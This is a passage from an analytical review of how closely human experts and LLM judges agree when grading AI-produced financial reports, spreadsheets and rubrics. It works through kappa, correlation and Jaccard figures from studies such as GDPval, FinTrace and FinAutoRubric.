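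The 86.7% result also comes from only one judge. In another test, GPT-5.6-sol gave the same mark as Claude Opus 4.8 on only 73.5% of items and was stricter on average, so a developer who changed judges could not assume that the result still applied.

### Almost perfect agreement

Krumdick and colleagues report far closer agreement on spreadsheets that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 built for ten tasks. Two or three people graded each spreadsheet, and their scores correlated at 0.986 with one another and 0.965 with a lead expert's. These correlations compare point scores, while the kappas above compare single marks. Several features of the study would also raise the correlations.

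Adding up marks hides disagreement. Suppose two analysts disagree on 19 of 100 equally weighted criteria. If the first passes ten of those and fails nine, and the second does the reverse, their totals differ by only one point. They could give almost identical totals to a series of reports while disagreeing about what is wrong with each one.

The spreadsheets also varied widely in quality, with published scores from 35% to 81% and a standard deviation of about 13 points. If 0.965 is the correlation between total scores, one grader's error was only about 2.4 points. With the same error, the correlation would fall to about 0.73 if the standard deviation in quality were 4 points. A developer comparing two versions of the same model might well have drafts that similar, and the graders would be much less reliable for that comparison.

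The paper does not state whether the correlation is between total scores or between the points given on separate parts of the rubric. Correlating the points on separate parts can produce a high figure even when graders barely agree on the quality of the work, because some parts are worth far more than others. In this invented example, two graders mark four parts of a model of Alder.

| Part of the rubric | Points available | First grader | Second grader |
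|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | 50 | 40 | 45 |
| Forecasts | 20 | 12 | 16 |
| Debt schedule | 15 | 12 | 6 |
| Layout | 5 | 2 | 5 |

The two graders' points correlate at 0.97 because both gave the most points to the part with the most available. As a share of the points available, the first grader's marks were high for the debt schedule and low for the layout, and the second grader's were the reverse. Those shares correlate at −0.63.

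The graders were also colleagues with similar backgrounds. They had finance degrees and two to three years' experience of working with financial data, and according to the paper they had more experience of building templates than of constructing models from scratch. A finance analyst guided them while they worked and checked their scorecards afterwards. If the published correlations use the checked scores, or if the lead expert started from the graders' scorecards, the marks were not fully independent. The graders agreed more closely with one another than with the expert, as shared training would lead one to expect, but this could also mean that the expert was less consistent.

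With the detailed rubric, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.627 with the human scores. If the human scores are as reliable as they appear, the ceiling on this correlation is about 0.99, so disagreement between people cannot explain the shortfall. Even if that reliability were only 0.59, the ceiling would be 0.77.

Without the rubric, the judge's correlation was 0.204. It used a short scoring guide written by someone without financial expertise, while the people it was compared with had graded by the rubric. Some of the improvement must therefore come from telling the judge what those people were looking for. The size of the improvement is also uncertain. If the correlations cover the 20 AI-built spreadsheets that people graded, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation with the rubric, 0.627, runs from about 0.26 to 0.84 and overlaps with the interval for 0.204.

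In the same study, a single finance expert graded the spreadsheets built by people, while the annotators graded those built by AI. The human-built spreadsheets averaged 77.2%, against 70.9% for GPT-5.4. An expert 6.3 points more lenient than the annotators would produce that gap even if the spreadsheets were equally good. The high correlations don't rule this out, because correlation doesn't measure how severe a grader is. A second grader on the human-built spreadsheets would have caught some of the expert's mistakes, and if that grader had been an annotator, the scores would also have shown whether the expert and the annotators applied the same standard.

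### A judge's figure with nothing beside it

*Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (Ding, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents CNFinBench, a set of 29 kinds of financial task, including drafting investment commentary, planning work for software agents and refusing improper requests. A panel of LLMs grades the open-ended answers. Three finance experts independently rated 10% of the samples from these tasks, and the mean kappa between the experts and the LLM judges was 0.74.

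That is higher than the judges' figures in *PRBench* and in the study by Luan and colleagues, but it measures only agreement between the judge and the experts. Without a figure for agreement among the experts, the highest kappa the judge could have reached is unknown. If the judge's errors are unrelated to the experts', its kappa cannot exceed the square root of theirs, so theirs must have been at least 0.74 squared, or 0.55. Agreement among the experts could then have been anywhere from slightly lower than in *PRBench* to almost perfect.

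Two parts of the design make agreement easier. In the standard setting, the models could write at most 512 tokens, or a few hundred words, so a grader had far less to weigh than in a research report. The 22 models also differed widely in quality, with average scores ranging from 0 to 88 out of 100 on a task that requires them to write instructions for other software. Any two graders will agree that an empty or irrelevant answer is bad, so a sample with many such answers will produce a higher kappa than a sample of competent ones.

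### A judge that cannot solve the problem

A judge can also disagree with experts because it does not know the answer. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested this with BFF-Bench, a set of 160 business and finance questions that financial professionals wrote, each with a full solution. In one question, a company leases telephones for two years and pays $3,000 at the start, $9,000 after one year and $9,000 after two. Accounting rules let the company spread the total cost of leasing cheap equipment evenly over the lease, so the expense for the first nine months is $7,875. An answer that records only the $3,000 paid so far looks plausible to a reader who does not know the rule.

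The researchers added 40 corrected questions in mathematics and reasoning and collected answers to all 200 questions from six models. Three people marked each of the 1,200 answers as correct, incorrect or not sure. The professionals who had written the finance questions marked the answers to those questions, with the reference solutions available to them.

Even under these conditions, all three annotators marked the answer "correct" or all three marked it "incorrect" for only 54% of answers. Two annotators agreed between 65% and 79% of the time, based on the published percentages. Some of the disagreement may come from the strict marking rule. One wrong step made the whole answer wrong, so a dispute about a single step could reverse the mark for a long solution. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers for which there was no majority or the majority was unsure, which removed 16% of the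 finance answers but only 5% of the others. Removing the most disputed answers raises the agreement that any judge can reach on the rest.

The researchers then gave LLM judges pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect, and asked which was correct. In one version, the judge first wrote its own solution and used it as the reference. GPT-4o's kappa with the experts was 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on questions it had answered wrongly. A judge with a wrong solution tends to reward answers that make the same mistake.

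Giving the judge a solution written by an expert restored much of the lost agreement. Qwen 2.5 7B could judge better with such a solution than GPT-4o, a much larger model, did without one. On the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' overall kappa was 0.46 with no reference. It rose to 0.69 with an expert's solution and fell to 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one. These models date from 2024 or early 2025. Newer ones would fail fewer of the questions, but the problem can return whenever a judge doesn't know enough to answer correctly.

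This affects how to read the *PRBench* result, because a rubric can give the judge the answer, as a reference solution does. A judge can mark "The first nine months cost $7,875" without knowing any accounting, but has to solve the problem to mark "The lease cost is correct." Akyürek and colleagues wanted every criterion to contain the information needed to mark it, so their judges could match the experts partly by reading what an expert had written. This agreement does not show that the judges could have noticed an error that the rubric didn't cover, as an experienced analyst might.

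### What the designs explain

The table brings together the results for the studies that compared a judge with people marking complete answers, reports or spreadsheets.

| Study | People who marked | Between the people | Judge with people | Judge compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues | Two experts, finance and law | 0.589 | 0.535 to 0.605 | Each expert |
| Luan and colleagues | Three analysts | 0.622 | 0.694 | Each analyst |
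| Lu and colleagues | Three expert annotators | 0.85, weighted | 0.81, weighted | Their consensus |
| Krumdick and colleagues | Two or three trained annotators | 0.986, correlation | 0.627, correlation | Human scores |
| Ding and colleagues | Three finance experts | Not given | 0.74 | The experts |

The spreadsheet graders' scores correlated almost perfectly, but the graders did not necessarily agree more on each criterion than the others did. The use of points, a wide range of quality, shared training and an analyst who checked the scorecards could account for most of the difference in correlation, though the study does not separate their effects.

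The annotators in the audit reached a weighted kappa of 0.85, while the analysts marking research reports reached only 0.62. The weighting does not explain the difference, because the annotators also gave exactly the same mark more often, although they had three marks to choose from instead of two. If the three marks were equally common, their unweighted kappa would be about 0.84. Two plausible reasons for the higher agreement are the detailed descriptions of each mark and leaving the discount rate to a numerical rule. Neither study tested these explanations by giving the same people both kinds of rubric.

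How the judge compared with the experts is harder to explain. It did better than they did in the reported figures for research reports, matched them on chat answers, and did worse in the audit. The audit result is more puzzling because the judge was compared with a consensus, which should have made it look better. Spreadsheets may be harder for an LLM to read than prose. Criteria written by LLMs, like those for the research reports, may also be easier for LLM judges to apply. Or the people in the audit may have been better graders. The studies differ in too many ways to decide between these explanations.

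None of the published comparisons groups the graders by how they invest, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from investment style.

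## Experts giving overall grades and preferences

A rubric fixes how much each criterion counts, but experts giving an overall grade decide that themselves. Suppose two analysts agree that the Alder memo deserves 5 out of 5 for evidence and 2 for clarity. If evidence makes up 80% of the first analyst's overall grade and 40% of the second's, the first will give the memo 4.4 and the second 3.2. Agreement on overall judgments also depends on whether experts score the work on a scale, sort it into better and worse, or choose between two versions.

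### Scores on a scale

Hirota and colleagues had experts score the product ideas in a dataset called PBIG-DATA. LLM systems wrote the ideas from patents in language technology, computer science and materials chemistry. Each idea is a short pitch that describes a product, how to build it and how it differs from its rivals. Unlike an investment memo, it includes no valuation or recommendation to invest.

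The experts had at least five years' experience in their field and scored six qualities, each on a scale of four or five levels described in writing. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha for two of the three fields.

| Quality | Language technology | Materials chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Technical validity | −0.03 | −0.28 |
| Innovativeness | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Competitive advantage | −0.08 | −0.02 |
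| Need validity | −0.23 | 0.05 |
| Market size | 0.48 | 0.08 |

Most of these values are close to zero and five are negative. Each field had about 100 ideas, and each idea received fewer than two scores per quality on average, so small differences between the alphas mean little. Surprisingly, the experts still agreed on innovativeness better than on most other qualities, even though one level of its scale is for a use the grader "hadn't thought of", which depends on what the grader already knows.

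The scoring procedure may have lowered some of the alphas. Experts scored the other qualities only if an idea reached at least 3 out of 4 on specificity, and removing the weakest ideas leaves less variation for graders to agree on. This can't explain the result for specificity, which every expert scored before the cutoff applied.

Alpha can be negative even when experts rank ideas in the same order. If one expert gives four ideas 3, 3, 4 and 4 and a more severe expert gives them 1, 1, 2 and 2, alpha is −0.40 when calculated from squared differences. Hirota and colleagues found that the experts' average scores differed widely, especially for need validity and market size, so differences in severity probably account for part of the disagreement.

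Agreement was higher in *FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents that look up data to answer financial questions. Six annotators, working in three pairs, scored the agents' work from 1 to 5. Each pair scored ten samples from one model on each of three qualities. One of these, "final answer quality", combined accuracy, completeness, clarity and presentation in a single score. The other two concerned the steps the agent took.

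The annotators' alpha for final answer quality was 0.567, while the LLM judge's weighted kappa with the human consensus was 0.720. These figures do not show that the judge was more reliable than the annotators. The kappa compares the judge with the mean of two annotators' scores, which is easier to match than one person's scores. If alpha is treated as the reliability of one annotator's scores, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the mean a reliability of 0.72. A third annotator's correlation with that mean would then be

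$$\sqrt{0.567 \times 0.724} \approx 0.64$$

The table repeats the calculation for the other two qualities.

| Quality | Two annotators, alpha | Judge with their mean, weighted kappa | Third annotator with their mean, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer quality | 0.567 | 0.720 | 0.64 |
| Relevance of the agent's steps | 0.709 | 0.631 | 0.77 |
| Logical order of the steps | 0.979 | 0.857 | 0.98 |

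The judge's lead on final answer quality falls from 0.15 to 0.08. With 30 answers, the margin of error is nearly 0.2 either way, so the judge may be no better than another annotator. On the other two qualities, the judge did worse than the estimate for a third annotator.

The alpha of 0.979 looks too high. The two annotators in each pair gave average scores 0.2 points apart on this quality. If the scores had a standard deviation of one point, that gap alone would keep alpha at or below 0.95, even if annotators could give half points.

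On final answer quality, two of the three pairs gave averages 0.8 points apart. With the same standard deviation, differences in severity would account for about half of the squared disagreement. Cao and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how annotators weighed completeness, clarity and numerical accuracy, and add that every annotator ranked the three models in the same order. However, no annotator scored more than one model. One annotator gave GPT-5.4 an average of 2.4, and another gave Qwen3.5-397B an average of 2.9. The overall ranking may be right, but the study can't show that any individual annotator would have produced it.

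### Sorting work into better and worse

Experts who use the scale differently may still pick out the same good ideas. To test this, Hirota and colleagues took the ideas that each expert scored above that expert's own median and measured how far two experts' selections overlapped. They used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of ideas in both selections by the number in at least one:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

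If two experts each pick five of the same ten ideas and have three picks in common, they have picked seven different ideas between them, so the index is 3/7, or 0.43.

The published values include 0.33, 0.42, 0.43 and 0.71. Hirota and colleagues compare the Jaccard index with alpha and conclude that experts agree more on which ideas are strong than on exact scores. But chance agreement gives an alpha of zero and a Jaccard index above zero. If two experts each choose half of the ideas at random, about a quarter of the ideas will be in both selections and three quarters in at least one, so the expected index is 1/3.

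Guessing would therefore produce an index of 0.33. The 0.43 in the example is only slightly better, because the experts share three of their five choices and would share 2.5 on average by guessing. If each selection is exactly half of the ideas, indices of 0.42 and 0.43 correspond to a kappa of about 0.2, and 0.71 corresponds to 0.66.

The selections may not be exact halves, because many ideas share the same score on a four-point scale. Suppose each expert scores a quarter of the ideas 2, half of them 3 and the rest 4. The median is 3, and the overlap expected by chance depends on which of the ideas that scored 3 are selected.

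| Ideas in the selection | Share of all ideas | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Those scored 4 | 25% | 0.14 |
| Those scored 4 and half of those scored 3 | 50% | 0.33 |
| Those scored 3 or 4 | 75% | 0.60 |

Other figures in the paper suggest that some selections contained more than half of the ideas. For technical validity, one LLM judge's selections had an average index of 0.59 with the experts' selections, but the judge's top half contained 46% of each expert's top half, which is slightly worse than guessing. If every selection had been exactly half of the ideas, a 46% overlap would give an index of about 0.30.

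Selections this large could make 0.71 much less impressive. If each expert selected 75% of the ideas, an index of 0.71 would correspond to a kappa of only 0.32. The lower published values must come from smaller selections, because any two selections of 75% have an index of at least 0.5.

The contrast between scores and selections is therefore weaker than it looks. Some groups of experts probably did agree more on which ideas were strong than on scores, partly because using each expert's own median removes differences in how severely they grade. But a Jaccard index of 0.4 alongside an alpha near zero is poor evidence that the experts shared a standard. The paper's comparison of judges that imitate individual experts is separate evidence that some of the disagreement is consistent.

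Individuals also agree only weakly when they rate companies' annual reports. *In Search of Meaning* (El-Haj, Rayson and colleagues, 2019) matched each of 30 award-winning reports by large British companies with a report from the same year and industry that had not won. At a workshop, 37 academics and doctoral students in financial reporting each read four reports and scored them from 1 to 5 for clarity, without knowing which had won.

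The winners averaged 3.51 and the others 3.11. The researchers counted scores above 3 as high, and the winners received high scores 54% of the time and the others 34%. Both differences were statistically significant. A standard readability formula, which relies on features such as sentence length, gave the two groups nearly the same average.

El-Haj and colleagues describe considerable variation between the raters but report no agreement coefficient. The published figures allow a rough estimate. About 43% of the ratings were high, and most reports had only two or three raters. If the raters had given high ratings regardless of the report, the share of high ratings would have had a standard deviation of about 0.32 across reports, and the actual figure was about 0.31. Two raters of the same report therefore agreed hardly more often than they would by chance on whether it deserved a high rating,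 although the data are so limited that the chance-corrected agreement could be as high as 0.2.

This is consistent with the difference between winners and other reports, because averaging about 74 ratings for each group can reveal a shared preference too weak to make two individual ratings match. A developer could likewise find that experts on average prefer one model's memos to another's, even if a single expert's grade is weak evidence about a particular memo.

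The raters were specialists in financial reporting, not practising investors, and they judged the clarity of documents that companies had written about themselves. A fund's partners judging whether a memo supports its recommendation might agree with each other either more or less than these raters did.

### Choosing between two pieces of work

A grader can also compare two pieces of work and say which is better. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used this method to compare AI models with professionals in 44 occupations, including some in finance. The professionals based the tasks on their own work and supplied a finished version of each. Other experts in the same occupation then read the request and compared unlabelled versions of the work. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

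The comparisons were not completely blind. Some models had recognisable habits of style, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

Two experts agreed 70.8% of the time, and an automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with an expert 65.7% of the time. Experts could prefer one version or declare a tie. The agreement formula gives full credit when two verdicts match, half credit when only one is a tie, and none when the experts prefer opposite versions.

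Neither percentage is corrected for chance, which would produce at least 50% agreement under this formula. Chance agreement is much higher for weak models. GPT-4o's work beat the professional's in only 12.5% of comparisons. Ignoring ties, two graders who picked GPT-4o at random that often would agree 78% of the time. For GPT-5, which won 39% of comparisons, the figure is 52%. This helps explain why Patwardhan and colleagues found higher agreement on weaker models, though the graders may also have found those models' work easier to tell from a professional's. If chance agreement averaged 50% to 60% across the models, the experts' chance-corrected agreement was between 0.27 and 0.42.

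The five-point gap between the automated grader and the experts also understates how much the grader could improve. If each comparison has one right answer and experts make independent mistakes, the pass/fail formula gives a ceiling of 82% on the grader's agreement with an expert. On the same assumptions, the grader was right in about 74% of comparisons. If the experts disagreed only on comparisons where everyone was guessing, the ceiling would be 71%.

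In another test, the researchers gave new experts a sample of the cases in which GPT-5 had lost to the professional. The new experts preferred GPT-5's version in about 23% of their ratings. One expert's preference is therefore an unreliable label for a single task, even when the expert has spent an hour on it.

The paper reports win rates by sector and occupation, but agreement only by model. Its 70.8% agreement figure combines finance with occupations as different as nursing and journalism, so it cannot show whether financial analysts agree more or less than other professionals.

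Cao and colleagues report much closer agreement, with a kappa of 0.89, between an LLM judge and four financial experts who picked the best of three agents' attempts at each of 100 questions. The paper gives no separate figure for agreement among the experts. Many of the choices may have been easy, because the researchers deliberately included questions on which an agent had failed, and picking the best attempt takes little judgment when only one reaches a usable answer.

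### How much the question changes the answer

Some of the difference between these results comes from the form of the question. The table shows how much the same two experts would agree on four questions, assuming that their underlying opinions of the reports follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.60, that they are equally severe, and that they use every level equally often.

| Question | Same answer | Same answer by chance | Kappa | Weighted kappa |
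|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score the report from 1 to 10 | 19% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| Score the report from 1 to 4 | 43% | 25% | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| Is it in the better half? | 70% | 50% | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Which of two reports is better? | 70% | 50% | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The experts' opinions are the same in every row. Raw agreement and ordinary kappa rise as the question gets easier because the experts have fewer ways to differ. Weighted kappa falls because the simpler answers leave out information about how good each report is. A researcher could therefore use the same experts to argue for either a fine or a coarse scale by choosing the statistic.

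Haque and colleagues claim that a four-level scale from poor to excellent produces more accurate and consistent grading than a scale of 1 to 10, but they cite no test of this in the main text. In the table, exact agreement more than doubles when the scale goes from ten levels to four, even though neither expert's opinion changes.

For the last two questions, the expected agreement depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the experts' opinions:

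$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

This formula allows a rough comparison of scores with choices. If the alpha of 0.567 from Cao and colleagues is treated as a correlation, the formula gives 69% agreement on which of two answers is better. This is almost the same as the 70.8% that Patwardhan and colleagues found, so their figure is no evidence that choosing made their experts more consistent than the annotators who gave scores. The comparison is imperfect because alpha also counts differences in annotators' severity as disagreement, and because each pair in *GDPval* included a professional's work, which was usually better.

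Asking for a choice has the advantage of removing differences in severity. An expert who marks every memo 10 points lower than a colleague will make the same choices if they rank the memos in the same order. Sorting by each expert's own median also removes these differences, but a fixed pass mark does not. How much this helps depends on how much of the disagreement comes from severity. It might help a great deal for the first two pairs of annotators in *FinTrace*. For Slovic's two stockbrokers, severity accounted for only about a third of the average squared difference, so most of their disagreement would remain.

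Choices are also less useful when a fund needs to know whether a memo is good enough to send to its committee, because the better of two memos may still be unfit to send. They can also take a lot of time to collect. An expert grading ten memos gives ten grades, but ten memos form 45 pairs. At an hour per comparison, judging every pair once would take one expert more than a week of full-time work.

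No study described here asked the same experts to score, sort and choose between the same financial reports, so none can separate the effect of the type of question from differences in the experts and the material. The calculations suggest that much of the apparent gain in agreement on easier questions arises because experts are more likely to agree on them by chance, and that part of the rest comes from removing differences in how harshly experts grade.

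### Senior investors grading the same memo

There appears to be no published study in which senior investors with declared styles grade the same full investment memo or due-diligence report. Existing studies each cover part of this comparison.

The reports graded for Haque and colleagues are the closest in content. At least two experts graded each piece of equity research on comprehensiveness, coherence, quality of assumptions and analytical depth. The main results show only how closely the experts agreed with LLM judges. Publishing each expert's grades would show how closely the experts agreed with one another. To tell how much of their disagreement came from investment style, the researchers would also need to know how each expert invests.

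*GDPval* is closer in scale, since its tasks took a professional about seven hours on average. It can serve as a proxy for how often practitioners prefer the same finished piece of work, but not for how investors react to a thesis. The annual-report ratings cover complete documents and show how little two readers may agree, even on clarity.

PBIG-DATA includes experts who declared a technical or business background, but they are a limited substitute for analysts with two investment styles because specificity was the only quality both groups scored. The technical experts also scored technical validity, innovativeness and competitive advantage, while the business experts scored need and market size. The data therefore provide little evidence of whether people with different backgrounds would grade the same quality differently. Slovic's brokers did describe different investment styles, but there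 were only two brokers, and they rated invented companies.

A developer planning a panel of investors could use the 70.8% from *GDPval* as a rough starting point for choices between two memos. The figure would not help predict how a value investor and a growth investor would differ, because random mistakes and opposed schools of investing can produce the same percentage.

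## Whether experts would write the same rubric

Two analysts can give the same mark on every criterion in a rubric and still disagree about which criteria belong there and how many points each should be worth. In an invented example, a value investor and a growth investor agree on every mark for the Alder and Birch memos, but each decides separately how many points each criterion is worth.

| Criterion | Alder memo | Birch memo | Value investor's points | Growth investor's points |
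|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's revenue matches the audited accounts | met | met | 2 | 2 |
| The memo estimates what the assets would sell for | met | not met | 3 | 1 |
| The memo shows that cash flow covers the interest | met | not met | 2 | 1 |
| The memo gives evidence for its growth forecast | not met | met | 1 | 4 |
| The memo compares the company with its rivals | not met | met | 2 | 2 |

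Alder wins 7 to 5 using the value investor's points, and Birch wins 8 to 4 using the growth investor's. The two analysts' kappa is 1, and a judge that marked as they do would also have a kappa of 1 with each of them.

The ranking can change with the weights because each memo meets two criteria that the other fails. If Alder met every criterion that Birch met plus one more, it would rank higher under any positive weights. Disagreement about weights therefore matters most when reports have different strengths.

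### Splitting the disagreement into parts

ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance matters, raise a similar problem because each rating agency has in effect written its own rubric. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared six agencies' ratings of 924 companies. The correlations between agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, while credit ratings from different agencies correlate at 0.99. Berg and his colleagues point out that a credit rating has a fairly clear target, the chance of default, but ESG performance depends on what people value.

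The paper divides the disagreement into three parts. Scope is what an agency counts. One may include lobbying while another ignores it. Measurement is how an agency assesses what it counts. Two agencies that both count labour practices might measure them differently, one by staff turnover and the other by the number of lawsuits. Weight is how much each item contributes to the final rating.

To separate the sources of disagreement, the researchers sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and averaged each agency's indicators within a category. They then estimated each agency's category weights by regression, which reproduced the ratings with 79% to 99% accuracy. Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%.

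Rubrics are easier to compare because their weights are visible. The next table applies a simplified version of the method to two analysts. Each writes a 100-point rubric for another draft of the Alder memo and then marks the draft.

| Criterion | First analyst | Second analyst | Scope | Measurement | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue matches the accounts | 20 of 20 | 10 of 10 | – | 0 | 10 |
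| Evidence for growth | 20 of 20 | 0 of 30 | – | 25 | −5 |
| Recommendation follows | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Sale value of the assets | 30 of 30 | not included | 30 | – | – |
| Comparison with rivals | not included | 0 of 30 | 0 | – | – |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 30 | 25 | 5 |

Points for a criterion that only one analyst included count towards the scope part. For a shared criterion, the measurement part is the difference between the analysts' marks (1 for met, 0 for not met) multiplied by the average weight. The weight part is the difference between the weights multiplied by the average mark. The three parts add up to the 60-point gap. The analysts could look again at the growth evidence to settle the measurement part, but rereading would not settle whether the memo needed to value the assets.

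The split depends on which criteria a researcher treats as equivalent. Berg and colleagues note that if they had matched only identical indicators, all of the disagreement would have counted as scope. They repeated the analysis with a different set of categories and got consistent results. For the memo, if a researcher put "sale value of the assets" and "comparison with rivals" in one category, as two ways of checking the price, all 30 points of scope would move to measurement.

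The 6% for weight probably does not apply to short rubrics. The agencies use between 38 and 282 indicators each, so changing the weight of one has little effect. In a five-line rubric, one criterion can be worth 40% of the points.

The study also found that an agency that rated a company highly in one category tended to rate it highly in others. This rater effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores after allowing for the company and the category. An analyst who likes the Alder deal could similarly judge its growth evidence generously, and a disagreement about the thesis would then look like a disagreement about measurement.

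Making everyone use the same rubric would remove disagreement over scope and weight. In a later article, Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising ESG ratings because it would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could manipulate. A shared rubric has the same weakness, since analysts would agree more even if the rubric left out something important.

### The same criterion in different words

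Analysts who want to check the same thing may still word the criterion differently. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how the wording of instructions affects the labels that LLMs give to 253 answers from Japanese companies to investors. Four LLMs labelled each answer on a five-step scale from strong refusal to strong commitment, using five versions of the instructions.

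In one example, an investor asks whether a company would raise its dividend, and the company replies that it will consider the idea positively. Read literally, the reply is a weak commitment, but a reader who considers how the phrase is used might call it neutral, because in Japanese it can be a polite way of promising nothing.

Each model gave the same label under the literal and pragmatic instructions for 70.0% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 83.4% (Qwen3) of answers. The most common change was from weak commitment to neutral. The meaning of the instructions may not be the only cause, because the versions also differed in length and examples. Labels under a balanced version and a minimal one matched for only 68% to 81% of answers, so the amount of detail may affect labels as much as the interpretation does.

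The annotators of the original dataset agreed at a kappa of 0.877, so graders who share instructions can agree closely even on a task where different instructions would change many labels. Human experts might be less sensitive to wording than the models were, since they already know what such phrases usually mean, but the study did not test them.

Changing the instructions also changed which models looked best. On average, two versions of the instructions ranked 47% of model pairs in opposite orders, close to the 50% expected from unrelated rankings. But three of the four models had accuracies too close to tell apart, so much of this reordering was among near-ties.

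### The same answers under two rubrics

A stronger test is to score the same answers with two complete rubrics. *FinAutoRubric* does this to test a system in which LLM agents write a rubric for each question, following general guidance from experts. Eight AI models answered questions from three finance benchmarks, and the same three LLM judges scored the answers first with the benchmark's expert rubric and then with the generated one. One of the benchmarks is FrontierFinance, a set of 220 questions from the company Samaya, which is separate from the work of the same name by Krumdick and colleagues.

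| Benchmark | Expert criteria with a counterpart | Counterpart has the same expected value | Average difference in score | Pairs of answers in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFinanceBench | 77.7% | 60.8% | 19.0 points | about 81% |
| FrontierFinance | 44.6% | 40.7% | 22.2 points | about 76% |
| Finance Agent Benchmark | 93.5% | 80.8% | 19.2 points | about 84% |

The percentages in the last column are calculated from the paper's rank correlations, ignoring ties. On Finance Agent Benchmark, the generated rubrics covered almost everything the experts had asked for, but the scores still differed by 19 points on average, and about one in six pairs of answers changed order. These differences could come from expected values, weights, extra criteria in the generated rubrics, or inconsistent marking by the judges.

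Models wrote one rubric in each pair, so these figures do not measure how much two experts' rubrics would differ. Two experts with similar training might write rubrics that are more alike than these pairs, but a value investor and a credit analyst might not.

FrontierFinance accidentally allows a more direct comparison. The Agentic Analyst, a newsletter by a former hedge fund analyst who calls himself a competitor, found two nearly identical questions in it about how the payments company Marqeta makes money, with cut-off dates three days apart. One has a rubric of 8 criteria and the other has 44, of which 30 cover a six-year table of figures that neither question asks for. The same AI system scored 12 points higher on one question than on the other. The question with 44 criteria also suggests using Marqeta's stock-market listing document, but the newsletter says this explains only a few of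 the extra criteria. The post does not say whether the same person wrote both rubrics, and a single pair cannot show how common such differences are.

### Three analysts choose between rubrics

*FinAutoRubric* also asked three experienced analysts which rubric they would rather grade with. Each analyst compared the expert rubric with the generated one for the same 45 questions, without knowing which was which or seeing a reference answer. Each cell of the table shows the number of choices for the generated rubric, the number of ties, and the number of choices for the expert rubric, in that order.

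| Analyst | BigFinanceBench | FrontierFinance | Finance Agent Benchmark | All 45 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 / 0 / 0 | 15 / 0 / 0 | 9 / 1 / 5 | 39 / 1 / 5 |
| B | 11 / 1 / 3 | 13 / 0 / 2 | 10 / 0 / 5 | 34 / 1 / 10 |
| C | 6 / 3 / 6 | 14 / 1 / 0 | 14 / 1 / 0 | 34 / 5 / 6 |

All three analysts preferred the generated rubrics overall, but they disagreed about the exceptions. A and B gave the same verdict on 36 questions, A and C on 28, and B and C on 26. Their average agreement was 67%, but the generated rubric won so often that chance alone would produce about 66%. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance among several graders, was therefore only 0.03, which shows that the analysts did not single out the same questions. The paper also reports a Gwet's AC1 of 0.60. This statistic assumes much less chance agreement when one answer dominates, so the higher value mostly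 reflects the analysts' shared preference.

The published counts give a kappa of about 0.38 for A and B, −0.15 for A and C, and −0.06 for B and C. With 45 questions, the negative values could easily be due to chance, but C also had different preferences from the other two. The next table shows how often each of them chose the expert rubric, depending on which rubric had more rows.

| Analysts | Generated rubric has more rows | Generated rubric has the same number or fewer |
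|---|---|---|
| A and B together | 13 of 36 choices | 2 of 54 choices |
| C | 0 of 18 choices | 6 of 27 choices |

When A and B chose the expert rubric, it was usually the shorter one, but C never chose a shorter expert rubric. According to the paper, row count does not explain all the choices. Of the 18 questions in the first column, 14 come from one benchmark, so something else about that benchmark may have contributed.

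The analysts' comments support the idea that they wanted different things. A objected to points for inputs and intermediate calculations. B complained that a flat list of steps rewards progress even when the result is useless, and gave the example of an answer that stopped halfway but would still earn half the points. C called step-by-step grading "the biggest differentiator on calculation questions", because it shows where a mistake happened and prevents one error from losing the credit for the rest of the answer.

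A question from BigFinanceBench shows how much this choice can matter. The agent must calculate how fast the annual recurring revenue of Udemy, an online learning company, would grow if the company kept 97% of its existing $527.2 million and gained $25 million from new customers. The answer is 1.74%. The rubric has nine criteria, whose listed weights add up to 30 (the paper gives the total as 32). An agent that misread 97% as 96% but made no other mistake would fail five criteria and earn 6 points out of 30. If later steps earned credit when they followed correctly from the wrong figure, the agent would lose only the 3 points for the retention rate and earn 27. C noted that neither the expert rubrics nor the generated ones give this kind of credit.

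Either score can make sense. A fund that needs the right growth rate has little use for an answer that is 90% correct, but a developer investigating why an agent fails would learn more from the second rubric. The analysts therefore disagree about what a rubric is for, which may have nothing to do with how they invest.

They did sometimes agree that points were badly distributed. All three objected to a generated rubric that gave half its points to a new chief executive's name and start date, even though most of the question was about the share price.

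The preference for generated rubrics needs independent confirmation. The authors built one of the two rubrics in each pair, and the analysts work for LinqAlpha, the company behind the system. The generated rubrics also allotted their 100 points in tenths of a point, while the expert rubrics used whole numbers, so an analyst who had seen the company's rubrics before could have recognised them. The analysts' working conditions were not quite the same either, since Analyst A used an AI assistant to check figures on every question, C used one on most, and B used none. None of the three wrote a rubric for the comparison, so their preferences don't show what an analyst would have included without seeing either draft.

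### Whether standards vary between institutions

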